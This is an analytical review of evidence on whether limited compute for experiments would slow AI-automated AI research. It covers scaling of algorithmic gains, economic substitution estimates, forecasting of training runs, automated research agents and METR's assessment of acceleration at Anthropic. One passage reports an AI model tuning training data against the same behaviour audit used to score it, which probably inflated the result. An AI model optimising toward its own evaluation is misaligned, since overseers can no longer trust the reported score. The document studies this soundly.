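Most of the difference comes from how fast the models improve with compute. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and found that the rest fell as C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the modern transformer, where C is training compute. To match a transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to

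C^(0.093/0.067) = C^1.39.

The gain is this amount divided by C, so it grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. The gain was 7.9-fold at a loss that small transformers reach and 29-fold at a lower loss. The researchers estimate that it was about 77-fold at the compute typical of 2017.

They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of notable models in 2023:

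| Change | Gain in 2023 | Share of total, by logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's advice on model size to Hoffmann's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-independent changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The remaining gap of about 6.5-fold could come from data, tokenizers, many small improvements or errors in the extrapolation. Those errors could be large, since the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 when the researchers made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger.

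#### What progress would look like on fixed compute

At 10¹⁶ operations, the same method gives a total gain of only about 20-fold in 11 years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar comparison using figures from an earlier version of the paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for developers who kept increasing their compute, doubling every 7 months. For a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, it rose 155-fold, doubling every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the switch to transformers.

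For a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips is fixed, the slower figure looks like the better guide. However, Forethought notes that the opposite could be true. If more compute makes new kinds of improvement available, researchers with today's chips may have better improvements to find than their predecessors had. Large gains are also easier to notice, since even a badly built transformer would now clearly outperform an LSTM.

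#### How well small runs forecast a growing gain

The LSTM experiments support the reply that growth can be predictable. Each series of models took about 12 hours, and the final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017. This was enough to show that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The forecast of the size of that advantage in 2023 was uncertain by a factor of more than 70, but a developer choosing between the two architectures would have picked the transformer anywhere in that range. Unlike Gundlach and colleagues, however, researchers with hundreds of untested ideas would not know which comparison to make.

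The switch from Kaplan's advice on model size to Hoffmann's is a harder case. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute it saves, which gives these values:

| Compute under Kaplan's rule (operations) | Gain from switching to Hoffmann's |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.5 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 1.9 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |
| 10²⁵ | 46 |

A researcher who compared the rules at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations would have seen the gain disappear and might have concluded that the choice of rule didn't matter for large models. The last value is very rough because it relies on Hoffmann's original fit and on extrapolating Kaplan's rule far beyond the range it came from. The example still shows that a clear trend in small runs can reverse at larger scales.

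Gains that grow slowly with scale are also hard to detect in small experiments. Suppose a method's gain is 0.85 at 10¹⁷ operations and rises by 10% with each tenfold increase in compute. It is then 0.94 at 10¹⁸, 1.03 at 10¹⁹ and 2.2 at 10²⁷. If each measurement can be off by 10%, the three small runs can't distinguish this method from one that never helps, even though the method would halve the cost of a frontier run at 10²⁷ operations.

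Published estimates disagree on how the gain from mixture of experts grows with compute, even though the method is already widely used. Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain as a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites two studies that found it rises with compute, but one estimated a factor of 7 at 10²² operations and the other a factor of 20 at only 10²⁰.

### Gains that shrink in larger models

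Small runs can also make a method look too good. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimizers, the rules for updating a model's parameters during training. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer carefully and tested models with 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on up to eight times as much data as Hoffmann's rule recommends. The best group of new optimizers, which includes Muon, was 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast for the largest.

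If the speed-up kept falling at that rate, it would disappear at about 3 billion parameters. Two sizes are too few to establish this, and other comparisons found no decline. *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) reports that a version of AdamW with different learning rates for different parts of the model was nearly twice as fast as ordinary AdamW at every size from 120 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from the older switch from SGD to Adam hardly depended on scale in their much smaller models. Apart from any effect of scale, some of the large speed-ups in the literature came from comparisons with poorly tuned AdamW.

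The benefit of better data may also shrink with scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with the public methods and datasets of successive years from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Better data gave a gain of 12 over the period, and better methods a gain of 3.7. They suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text and need more of it. But many of the method improvements were meant to keep large runs stable or fit them into memory, so a small test would miss much of their value.

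A gain that shrinks with scale is less dangerous to a developer than one that appears only at larger scales. If an optimizer looks good at 100 million parameters, the team will probably test it at a billion and see the gain shrink before the frontier run. But the team may never retest a method that looks useless at 100 million, and so may miss one that would have helped in a larger model.

### The dispute over near-frontier experiments

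If experiments on small models can miss the best improvements, researchers may need near-frontier experiments, which use a substantial fraction of the compute of the largest runs. With a fixed stock of chips, better algorithms don't let a laboratory run more of these experiments. Doubling efficiency lets it train twice as many models of a given ability, but it can still run only 100 experiments that each use 1% of its compute.

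In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson gives two answers. Researchers might be able to extrapolate from experiments at ever smaller fractions of frontier scale, and history seems to show that near-frontier experiments aren't essential. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments close to their size. If those experiments had been a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but Davidson sees no sign that it did.

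One reply is that the world's total supply of near-frontier experiments is the wrong thing to count, because a single company can keep running as many by spending more. Suppose a company's largest run costs $1 million and it also runs 500 tests at 0.1% of that scale, for $1,000 each and $500,000 in total. When its largest run later costs $100 million, it can still run 500 tests at 0.1% of the new scale, for $100,000 each and $50 million in total. The company then has as many near-frontier experiments as before, even if the world as a whole has fewer.

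Davidson's argument then works only if the largest runs have also grown faster than the budgets of the companies that train them. A counter-reply tentatively suggested that they had. OpenAI's largest runs probably used far less than 10% of its compute in 2015, but that was no longer true by 2025. If a company's largest run grows from 1% to 10% of its research compute, and the rest goes to tests that each use 0.1% as much compute as that run, the number of tests it can run falls from 99,000 to 9,000.

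Josephson answered Davidson differently, arguing that leading laboratories now run "small" experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s, and that these may be large enough to reveal a scale-dependent gain without a frontier training run.

Gundlach and colleagues' results further weaken the historical argument. Measured progress can stay steady while researchers discover less, because larger runs increase the gains from earlier discoveries. Steady progress is therefore poor evidence that researchers were finding new methods as fast as before.

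#### How long the tests would take

Tests at 0.1% scale needn't hold up research for long. Suppose the full run occupies a cluster for 90 days. If the company runs its tests ten at a time on the same cluster, each has a tenth of the chips, and these are the results for a total budget of half the full run:

| Size of each test | Number of tests | Time per test | Rounds in 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
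| 0.1% of the full run | 500 | 22 hours | 50 |
| 1% of the full run | 50 | 9 days | 5 |

At 10% of full size, the company could run only five tests, and each would take 9 days even using the whole cluster. The smallest size at which a gain becomes visible therefore affects both how many ideas a laboratory can test and how long its research cycle takes.

Shorter frontier runs would help here too. If a company cuts its runs from 100 days to 10 on the same chips, a test that uses 0.1% of a frontier run's compute becomes ten times smaller, so the company can run ten times as many a year. The tests would also only have to predict the results of a smaller frontier run.

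### Estimating whether labour can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the question with data on how AI companies spend their money. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 and estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour. It measures how strongly a company changes its mix of the two when their relative price changes:

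σ = change in ln(compute/labour) / change in ln(wage/price of compute).

If σ is above 1, the company can readily substitute researchers for compute, and a huge supply of automated researchers could keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below 1, the shortage of compute eventually caps the speedup. At σ = 0, extra researchers are useless without extra compute. (The parameter ρ in Davidson's model is 1 − 1/σ, so his example of ρ = −0.2 corresponds to σ = 0.83.)

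Two estimates of σ gave opposite answers. With total research compute as the input, σ was 2.58, which makes labour a strong substitute for compute. With the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but zero is well within the margin of error.

The same behaviour can lead to both results, as in a hypothetical company whose staff and wages stay the same while the price of computation falls to a tenth. Its largest training run and its research compute both grow 1,000-fold in that time.

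| | Total research compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Change in price | 10 times cheaper | 100 times more expensive |
| Change in amount per researcher | 1,000 times as much | None |
| σ | ln 1,000 / ln 10 = 3 | 0 |

On the first reading, compute became cheaper and the company bought far more of it for each researcher. On the second, the price of an experiment rose a hundredfold and the company bought as many as before, as if it had no substitute for them. We can't tell from the data which reading is right without assuming whether experiments have to grow with frontier models to remain useful.

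In their first account of the work, Whitfill and Wu leaned towards the frontier version. They reasoned that if total compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate so much. They also warned of a serious weakness in the data. Because companies rarely disclose their research compute, Whitfill and Wu estimated it by multiplying each company's training compute by a fixed ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This nearly guarantees that the number of near-frontier experiments stays constant, as in the made-up company, and so pushes the second estimate towards zero.

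Better data on spending would fix only part of the problem, since companies may buy compute for many reasons besides its value for research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes more direct tests, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. Models of the intelligence explosion still often don't address whether compute for experiments is a bottleneck. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) cites Whitfill and Wu on this possibility but leaves the question to later research.

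### How developers divide their research compute

Developers already spend far more on research and development than on the final runs that produce their released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. For the Chinese companies, they used the spending each company disclosed when it went public and estimated the cost of final runs from each model's training compute. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

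| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

A company behind the frontier can copy ideas that others have tested, so one would expect it to use a larger share of its compute for final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and the estimates are uncertain. A single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated final-run compute, and without that family of models, the share MiniMax used for final runs would be about 12%. If the differences between companies are real, they are another reason to doubt the fixed ratio that Whitfill and Wu applied to every company and year.

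Some of the remaining R&D compute goes to generating synthetic data and to training models that the company never releases, which leaves less for experiments. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites guesses that generating data takes around 20% of compute.

If OpenAI had spent half of its 2024 R&D compute budget, excluding final training runs, on tests, it could have run about 4,700 tests that each cost 0.1% as much as the year's final runs combined, or 47 that each cost 10% as much. Each test would have done somewhat less computation than these percentages suggest, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

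## Using forecasts to decide which runs to start and stop

If a laboratory can run only 4,700 small tests or 47 large ones, its progress depends on how well it chooses them. The proponents' strongest reply to the sceptics is that more capable researchers would waste fewer runs by choosing better experiments, avoiding bugs, stopping hopeless runs early and predicting some results without a run. AI researchers call this judgement research taste, and *TastyBench*, a project to measure it, treats it as a multiplier on compute efficiency. It quotes *AI 2027* as saying that without better experiment selection "we'd hit sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks".

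### The slow-corporations argument

Nobody can yet observe a company whose researchers are all fast, expert AI systems. So in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland suggest first imagining a change in the opposite direction. They compare three companies, each with total compute equal to 10 million H100 chips running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
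|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median of a leading AI company | Similar to leading AI companies | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp has 200,000 AI researchers, each 50 times as fast as a person, working for one calendar year. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so AutomatedCorp should make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times. By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp should expect automation to speed up progress only a little.

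Adding labour could still help less than removing it hurts. A farm would lose most of its wheat with a hundredth of its usual water but gain little from a hundred times as much. If AI companies already balance their spending on staff and chips, they may likewise gain little from much more labour. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt this because research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and researchers found uses for it throughout.

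A critic in the discussion of the post replied that the number of near-frontier experiments had not grown in the same way. Researchers have published many ideas that looked promising in small tests but gave no benefit, or did harm, at larger scale. The critic guessed that developers therefore test new methods with at least 1% of the final run's compute, but had no first-hand evidence. Developers still use transformers and other methods that date from much smaller models, so the objection does not apply to every small-scale result. But if every promising idea needs a test at 1% of frontier scale, better judgement can reduce the number of bad ideas that reach that test, while each test may still take about nine days.

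The thought experiment also sets aside how long runs last. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore any benefit AutomatedCorp would get from spreading one run over several of its 50 years, and any trouble SlowCorp would have fitting a run into a week. One commenter, who found this hard to do, imagined a second SlowCorp whose staff work one four-hour session a year for 50 years while the chips run continuously, and expected it to achieve much more than the first with about the same hours of labour. So some of the intuition that SlowCorp would be slow comes from waiting for runs, which AutomatedCorp would also have to do. AutomatedCorp's researchers could do about 12 years' worth of human thinking during a 90-day run.

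Amdahl's law shows how much better the judgement would have to be. Suppose researchers work 50 times as fast and waiting takes up half of today's research cycle. Without better judgement, research goes only about twice as fast. To reach Greenblatt's factor of 20, researchers would have to cut the waiting per useful result by a factor of 12.5. If waiting is only a tenth of the cycle, cutting it by a factor of about 3 is enough.

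### Predicting which idea will work

Researchers can already test part of this judgement, because published papers record which ideas did better. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training. Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper, which makes unfair comparisons less likely. Each pair had results on at least three benchmarks, and the researchers counted the idea that did better on most of them as the winner.

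The main danger was that a model might already have seen the answer. The base model was GPT-4.1, whose training data ended on 1 June 2024, and every test pair contained at least one idea published after that date. The system could search for related papers, but only earlier ones, and the descriptions of the ideas left out their results. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the original papers, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5% over four rounds.

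| Who predicted | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 before special training | 1,585 | 51.9% |
| GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 older pairs | 1,585 | 77% |
| The trained system, on language research | 45 | 64.4% |
| Majority of five human experts | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best human expert on each topic | 45 | 60.0% |
| The trained system, on unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% |

The comparison with experts is less decisive than it looks from the percentages. The system got 29 of the 45 pairs right, the experts' majority vote got 22, and the best experts got 27, though Wen and colleagues chose the best experts by their answers on these same pairs. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, much less than a researcher would normally take before starting a costly project.

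The test on unpublished ideas is the closest to real use, since no model could have read about them. People had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. The system got 21 of 33 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Wen and colleagues also tested whether the system relied on shortcuts, for example by adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, and found that it was robust to most of these changes.

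In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) reached a similar accuracy with a much smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and trained a model with 8 billion parameters, which chose the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. However, they left out pairs with close scores, which are common when researchers look for small improvements. Both studies rely on published benchmark results, so neither shows whether the better idea would still be better in a frontier model.

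To see how much such accuracy helps, suppose that 20 of 100 ideas would beat the current method and that a screen is equally accurate on good and bad ideas.

| Accuracy of the screen | Ideas tested | Successes found | Tests per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 100 | 20 | 5.0 |
| 64% | 42 | 13 | 3.3 |
| 77% | 34 | 15 | 2.2 |

The better screen reduces the number of tests needed per success by a factor of 2.3, and the weaker one by a factor of 1.5. Even if good ideas were extremely rare, the better screen could not achieve more than a factor of 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3. It also rejects nearly a quarter of the good ideas, which matters less when automated researchers can easily produce new ones.

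### Judging safety proposals

Some research has no benchmark score to predict. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models choose the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. An AI system wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test had 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher was confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

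The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Baig and colleagues estimated the human figure by taking a score for each proposal from someone outside the original discussion and checking which proposal scored higher. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

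The comparison favours people in that they could confer with each other, while the models could not. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, its creators accepted that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked. A commenter estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that both people and models needed more time to reach a considered opinion.

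More importantly, the test measures agreement, and nobody knows which of the proposals would have worked. The majority of experts in Wen and colleagues' study did no better than chance when there was a known result to predict. A low score on TASTE is therefore weak evidence that models would choose bad experiments, but it does not support the claim that they already choose better than people.

### Forecasting a run from its first fifth

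Once a run has started, its early results provide much better evidence than a description of the idea. For the TEA LEAVES benchmark of November 2026, Zhao and colleagues collected 682 real training runs: 150 each from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 232 from individual users of a public model library. A forecaster was given the first 20% of a run's curve, the run's settings, a description and parts of the code, and predicted the curve at eight later points, from 30% of the run to the end.

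The runs use different units, so the researchers compared each forecast with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the last observed value never changes. For each run,

error ratio = average error of the forecast / average error of repeating the last value.

The skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean of these ratios. Suppose a run's loss is 3.00 at the 20% mark, and later values differ from 3.00 by 0.20 on average. A forecast that misses those values by 0.07 on average has an error ratio of 0.35 and a skill score of 0.65. A perfect forecast scores 1, repeating the last value scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

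| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning, mostly rewards | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Individual users' runs | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Language models add little when forecasting loss curves. The best curve-fitting method uses only the numbers, and it tied on pretraining alone with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that produced the 0.66. The description and code helped more with rewards, which are noisier, and raised Claude Opus 5's skill there from 0.33 to 0.43. Most of the drop in the last row is due to sparse records for many of the individual users' runs.

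GPT-5.6 Sol's error in forecasting loss curves fell by 39% when it was also given the full curves of the three most similar runs in a database of 1,726, whereas letting models run code and search the literature usually changed little. A large developer has far more runs of its own to compare with, so it could probably forecast better than these results suggest. But an unusual design has few similar runs to learn from. One specialised predictor's skill fell from 0.79 to 0.28 when it could no longer learn from other runs in the same sweep (a set of runs that vary a few settings).

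#### Runs that fail

No method reliably predicted failure. Zhao and colleagues compared 100 failed runs with 200 similar healthy ones. When the failure was 2% of the run's planned length away, the best language models rated the failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it was 10% away, they did so between 61% and 67% of the time.

The researchers also tested monitors that could stop a run, allowing one false alarm for every five healthy runs. The best monitor caught 41% of the failures, excluding one that tracked the same quantity the researchers had used to label many runs as failed. The test used only the recorded curves, settings, descriptions and code, and gradients or the model's outputs may give earlier warning.

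### Choosing which runs to continue

A forecast can be inaccurate and still rank runs correctly. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small language models, half of them with a code change that stopped part of the model from learning after step 150. This was after the first 20% of the run, so the early curves showed no sign of the change. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead at the 20% mark gave the right answer 46% of the time.

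The perfect score is less impressive because all 36 pairs tested the same change with different settings and random starting points, so a model that understood the change once would get every pair right. GPT-5.6 Sol also estimated the size of the effect well, predicting that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, compared with an actual increase of 0.116. On a second change, a different schedule for lowering the learning rate, Claude Opus 5 got 73% of 33 pairs right.

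The researchers then replayed ten existing pretraining sweeps with 85 runs in total. Every run got 20% of its budget, and only the most promising continued. If m of n runs continue, the sweep uses this share of its full budget:

0.2 + 0.8 × m/n.

If a laboratory had continued only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first in each sweep, that run's final loss would have been, on average, within 1% of the sweep's range from the best. To do as well by keeping the runs that were ahead at the 20% mark, the laboratory would have had to continue a quarter of the runs in one group of sweeps and half in the other. Compared with that method, the forecasts would have saved 33.5% of the training budget in the first group and 42.6% in the second. They would have saved about two-thirds compared with finishing every run. But on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the forecasts were no better than keeping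 the current leaders.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to forecast the progress of AI research agents, which make repeated attempts to improve a score. The models' forecasts for a single agent were no better than repeating its last score. But given the first 20% of all the agents' runs on each task, the models could rank the tasks fairly well by how much improvement was still to come. This could help a laboratory decide which tasks to give its agents next, even if it can't predict which agent will succeed.

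#### Saved compute and saved time

Reducing the training budget doesn't automatically shorten the wait. Suppose a laboratory compares eight designs, each on an eighth of its chips, and a full run takes ten days.

| What the laboratory does after day 2 | Share of compute used | Time until it can move on |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes all eight runs | 100% | 10 days |
| Finishes the two leaders | 40% | 10 days |
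| Finishes only the run with the best forecast | 30% | 10 days |
| Finishes that run on all the chips | 30% | At least 3 days |
| Finishes none and acts on the forecast | 20% | 2 days |

In the third row, the laboratory saves 70% of the compute but no time. It can use the freed chips for other experiments, which helps if it was short of chips. To save time, it has to spread the remaining run over the freed chips, up to the limits set by batch size and communication, or decide that it doesn't need the finished model. Doing without the finished model works only for experiments meant to test an idea, and it depends on the forecast being right. Some reinforcement learning methods start slowly but perform better by the end, as Khatri and colleagues found with large batches, so a poor forecast could lead the laboratory to reject the best design.

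### The effect on the research cycle

The table uses these results to estimate roughly how much waiting better judgement could avoid. It assumes that researchers work 50 times as fast as people and that experiments happen one after another. It also applies the screens from the earlier example and treats a forecast at the 20% mark as if it were as good as the final result.

| Improvement in judgement | Reduction in waiting | Speed-up if waiting is half the cycle | Speed-up if waiting is a tenth |
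|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Screening ideas with 64% accuracy | 1.5 times | 3.0 | 12 |
| Screening ideas with 77% accuracy | 2.3 times | 4.4 | 16 |
| Deciding after 20% of each run | 5 times | 9.1 | 26 |
| The better screen and early decisions | 11 times | 19 | 37 |

The last row comes close to Greenblatt's factor of 20 even when waiting is half the cycle, so the proponents' reply is numerically plausible. But that row combines the best result on published ideas with a forecast that is never wrong, and such forecasts have so far worked well only for pretraining loss. For reinforcement learning, the evidence supports at most the screening rows. If the laboratory would have tested the rejected ideas in parallel, screening saves compute but little time. Human researchers already screen ideas and stop bad runs, so today's pace includes part of the improvement.

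Avoiding bugs saves time on both kinds of run. If a quarter of runs have to start again because of a bug found at the end, each usable result takes an average of 1.33 runs, and bug-free code would cut the waiting by a quarter.

A frontier run that produces the next model has to finish, no matter how well researchers can predict its result. Compute saved elsewhere can shorten it only by freeing chips. Suppose a laboratory divides its chips equally between experiments and a 90-day frontier run, and better forecasts cut the compute needed for experiments by 40%. The frontier run could then use 1.4 times as many chips and finish in 64 days, if its speed rose in proportion to the number of chips. Early warning of failure would save less time, since even a perfectly reliable warning that came 10% of the run's length in advance would save only nine days.

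## What research done by AI systems shows so far

AI systems already choose, run and judge some experiments on their own, nearly always on problems that a short run can test. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program that has an AI agent try to improve a language model's training code. The agent changes the code, trains the model for exactly five minutes on one chip, and keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting text it wasn't trained on. According to Garry's List, the agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight.

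The agent completes about twelve five-minute runs an hour, so it spends almost all its time waiting for results, and a much faster agent would complete hardly any more experiments. But because each run is so short, the agent can make 100 attempts in one night, each building on the last. A laboratory whose tests took nine days each would need about two and a half years to make 100 successive attempts.

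Karpathy reported that after about two days the agent had found roughly 20 changes that lowered a small model's loss, and that they also helped a model with twice as many layers. According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, the changes together cut the time to train a model as good as GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours on eight H100s. Karpathy had already optimised the training code heavily.

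Some gains from one session did not appear in the next, and Karpathy called the results "fragile". An agent that tests hundreds of changes on the same text will keep a few that helped only by chance. The five-minute limit also favours changes that improve results quickly over ones that start slowly but end better.

### Half-hour experiments on alignment

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), without making the model less capable. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each experiment, an agent proposed a method, trained a model with 2 billion to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one chip, sent the model to a separate evaluator,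 and posted the result to a forum that all five could read.

The agents produced 1,601 methods. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though this is a much smaller increase than the jump to a frontier model.

The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with AI safety experience, who each had up to eight hours. On all seven failures they worked on, the agents found a better method than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people could not test an idea and revise it, while the agents could do so dozens of times. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 noisy results. The comparison is better evidence for the value of a short research cycle than for the agents' judgement.

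These figures give a rough estimate of how much time the agents spent waiting for training. Five agents working for at most 48 hours had at most 240 hours in total, or 1.6 hours for each of the 150 methods. Training took half an hour per method, at least 30% of the time spent on each, so faster agents could at most triple the pace unless they also shortened the runs. Evaluation also took time, which lowers the limit further.

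In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, or about one every 70 minutes. The best solution used only about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on them scored 65% on an automated audit of behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, so the score probably overstates how well the trained model behaves. Even so, the test shows that a research cycle on a large, recent model can take about an hour when the change is a small amount of fine-tuning.

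Chen and colleagues warn that this pace may not last. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers would need many long runs to observe them reliably. Capability research on long tasks has the same problem, since a single rollout can take a day.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Results from agents working on one narrow task provide little evidence about how fast a whole company's research progresses. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence of company-wide speed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

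METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It compared growth since October 2025 with the earlier rate:

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
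| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

According to METR, the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that if only public models are counted, a single jump in the spring of 2026 could explain the results, with no other change of pace. That explanation is much harder to defend when internal models are included.

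METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

METR's public report omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact it. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, so readers can't see what METR learned about how long runs take or how much of the research cycle people spend waiting for them. They have only METR's conclusion, which Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes as no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This conclusion deserves some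 weight because METR saw data that the sceptics haven't, but it covers only a year.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used the public findings to estimate, in three steps, how much AI speeds up the researchers themselves. Ajeya Cotra works with the report's authors at METR but did not see the redacted evidence.

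It starts from the two sources of effective compute, training compute and better methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Suppose training compute used to supply a share c of the growth. Methods must then improve

(2 − c)/(1 − c)

times as fast, which is 2.5 times if c is a third and 3 times if c is a half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and about AI's part in it.

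The next step assumes that labour and compute for experiments are about equally important, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas model:

speed of research = √(labour × compute for experiments).

If compute grows as usual, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in research, so making research 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so researchers need more help each month to keep the new pace. Cotra guesses that their own work now has to speed up about 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally reported.

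A labour speed-up of 10 is a stronger claim than it may sound. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a speed-up of 4 means that AI is as useful to the company as having staff who, without AI, did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, considered even a speed-up of 4 very unlikely at Anthropic.

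The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute are equally important. The range of 4 to 9 becomes 3.5 to 7.4 if labour has an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5, and 8 to 27 if compute is twice as important as labour.

#### More compute for experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions a different assumption, that compute for experiments stayed on its usual path. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training models, which is a separate budget. A company whose researchers become K times as productive has a strong reason to give them K times as many chips for tests. In a model with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, research then goes

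K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

times as fast. On this account, a labour speed-up of only 2 or 3 would be enough at first.

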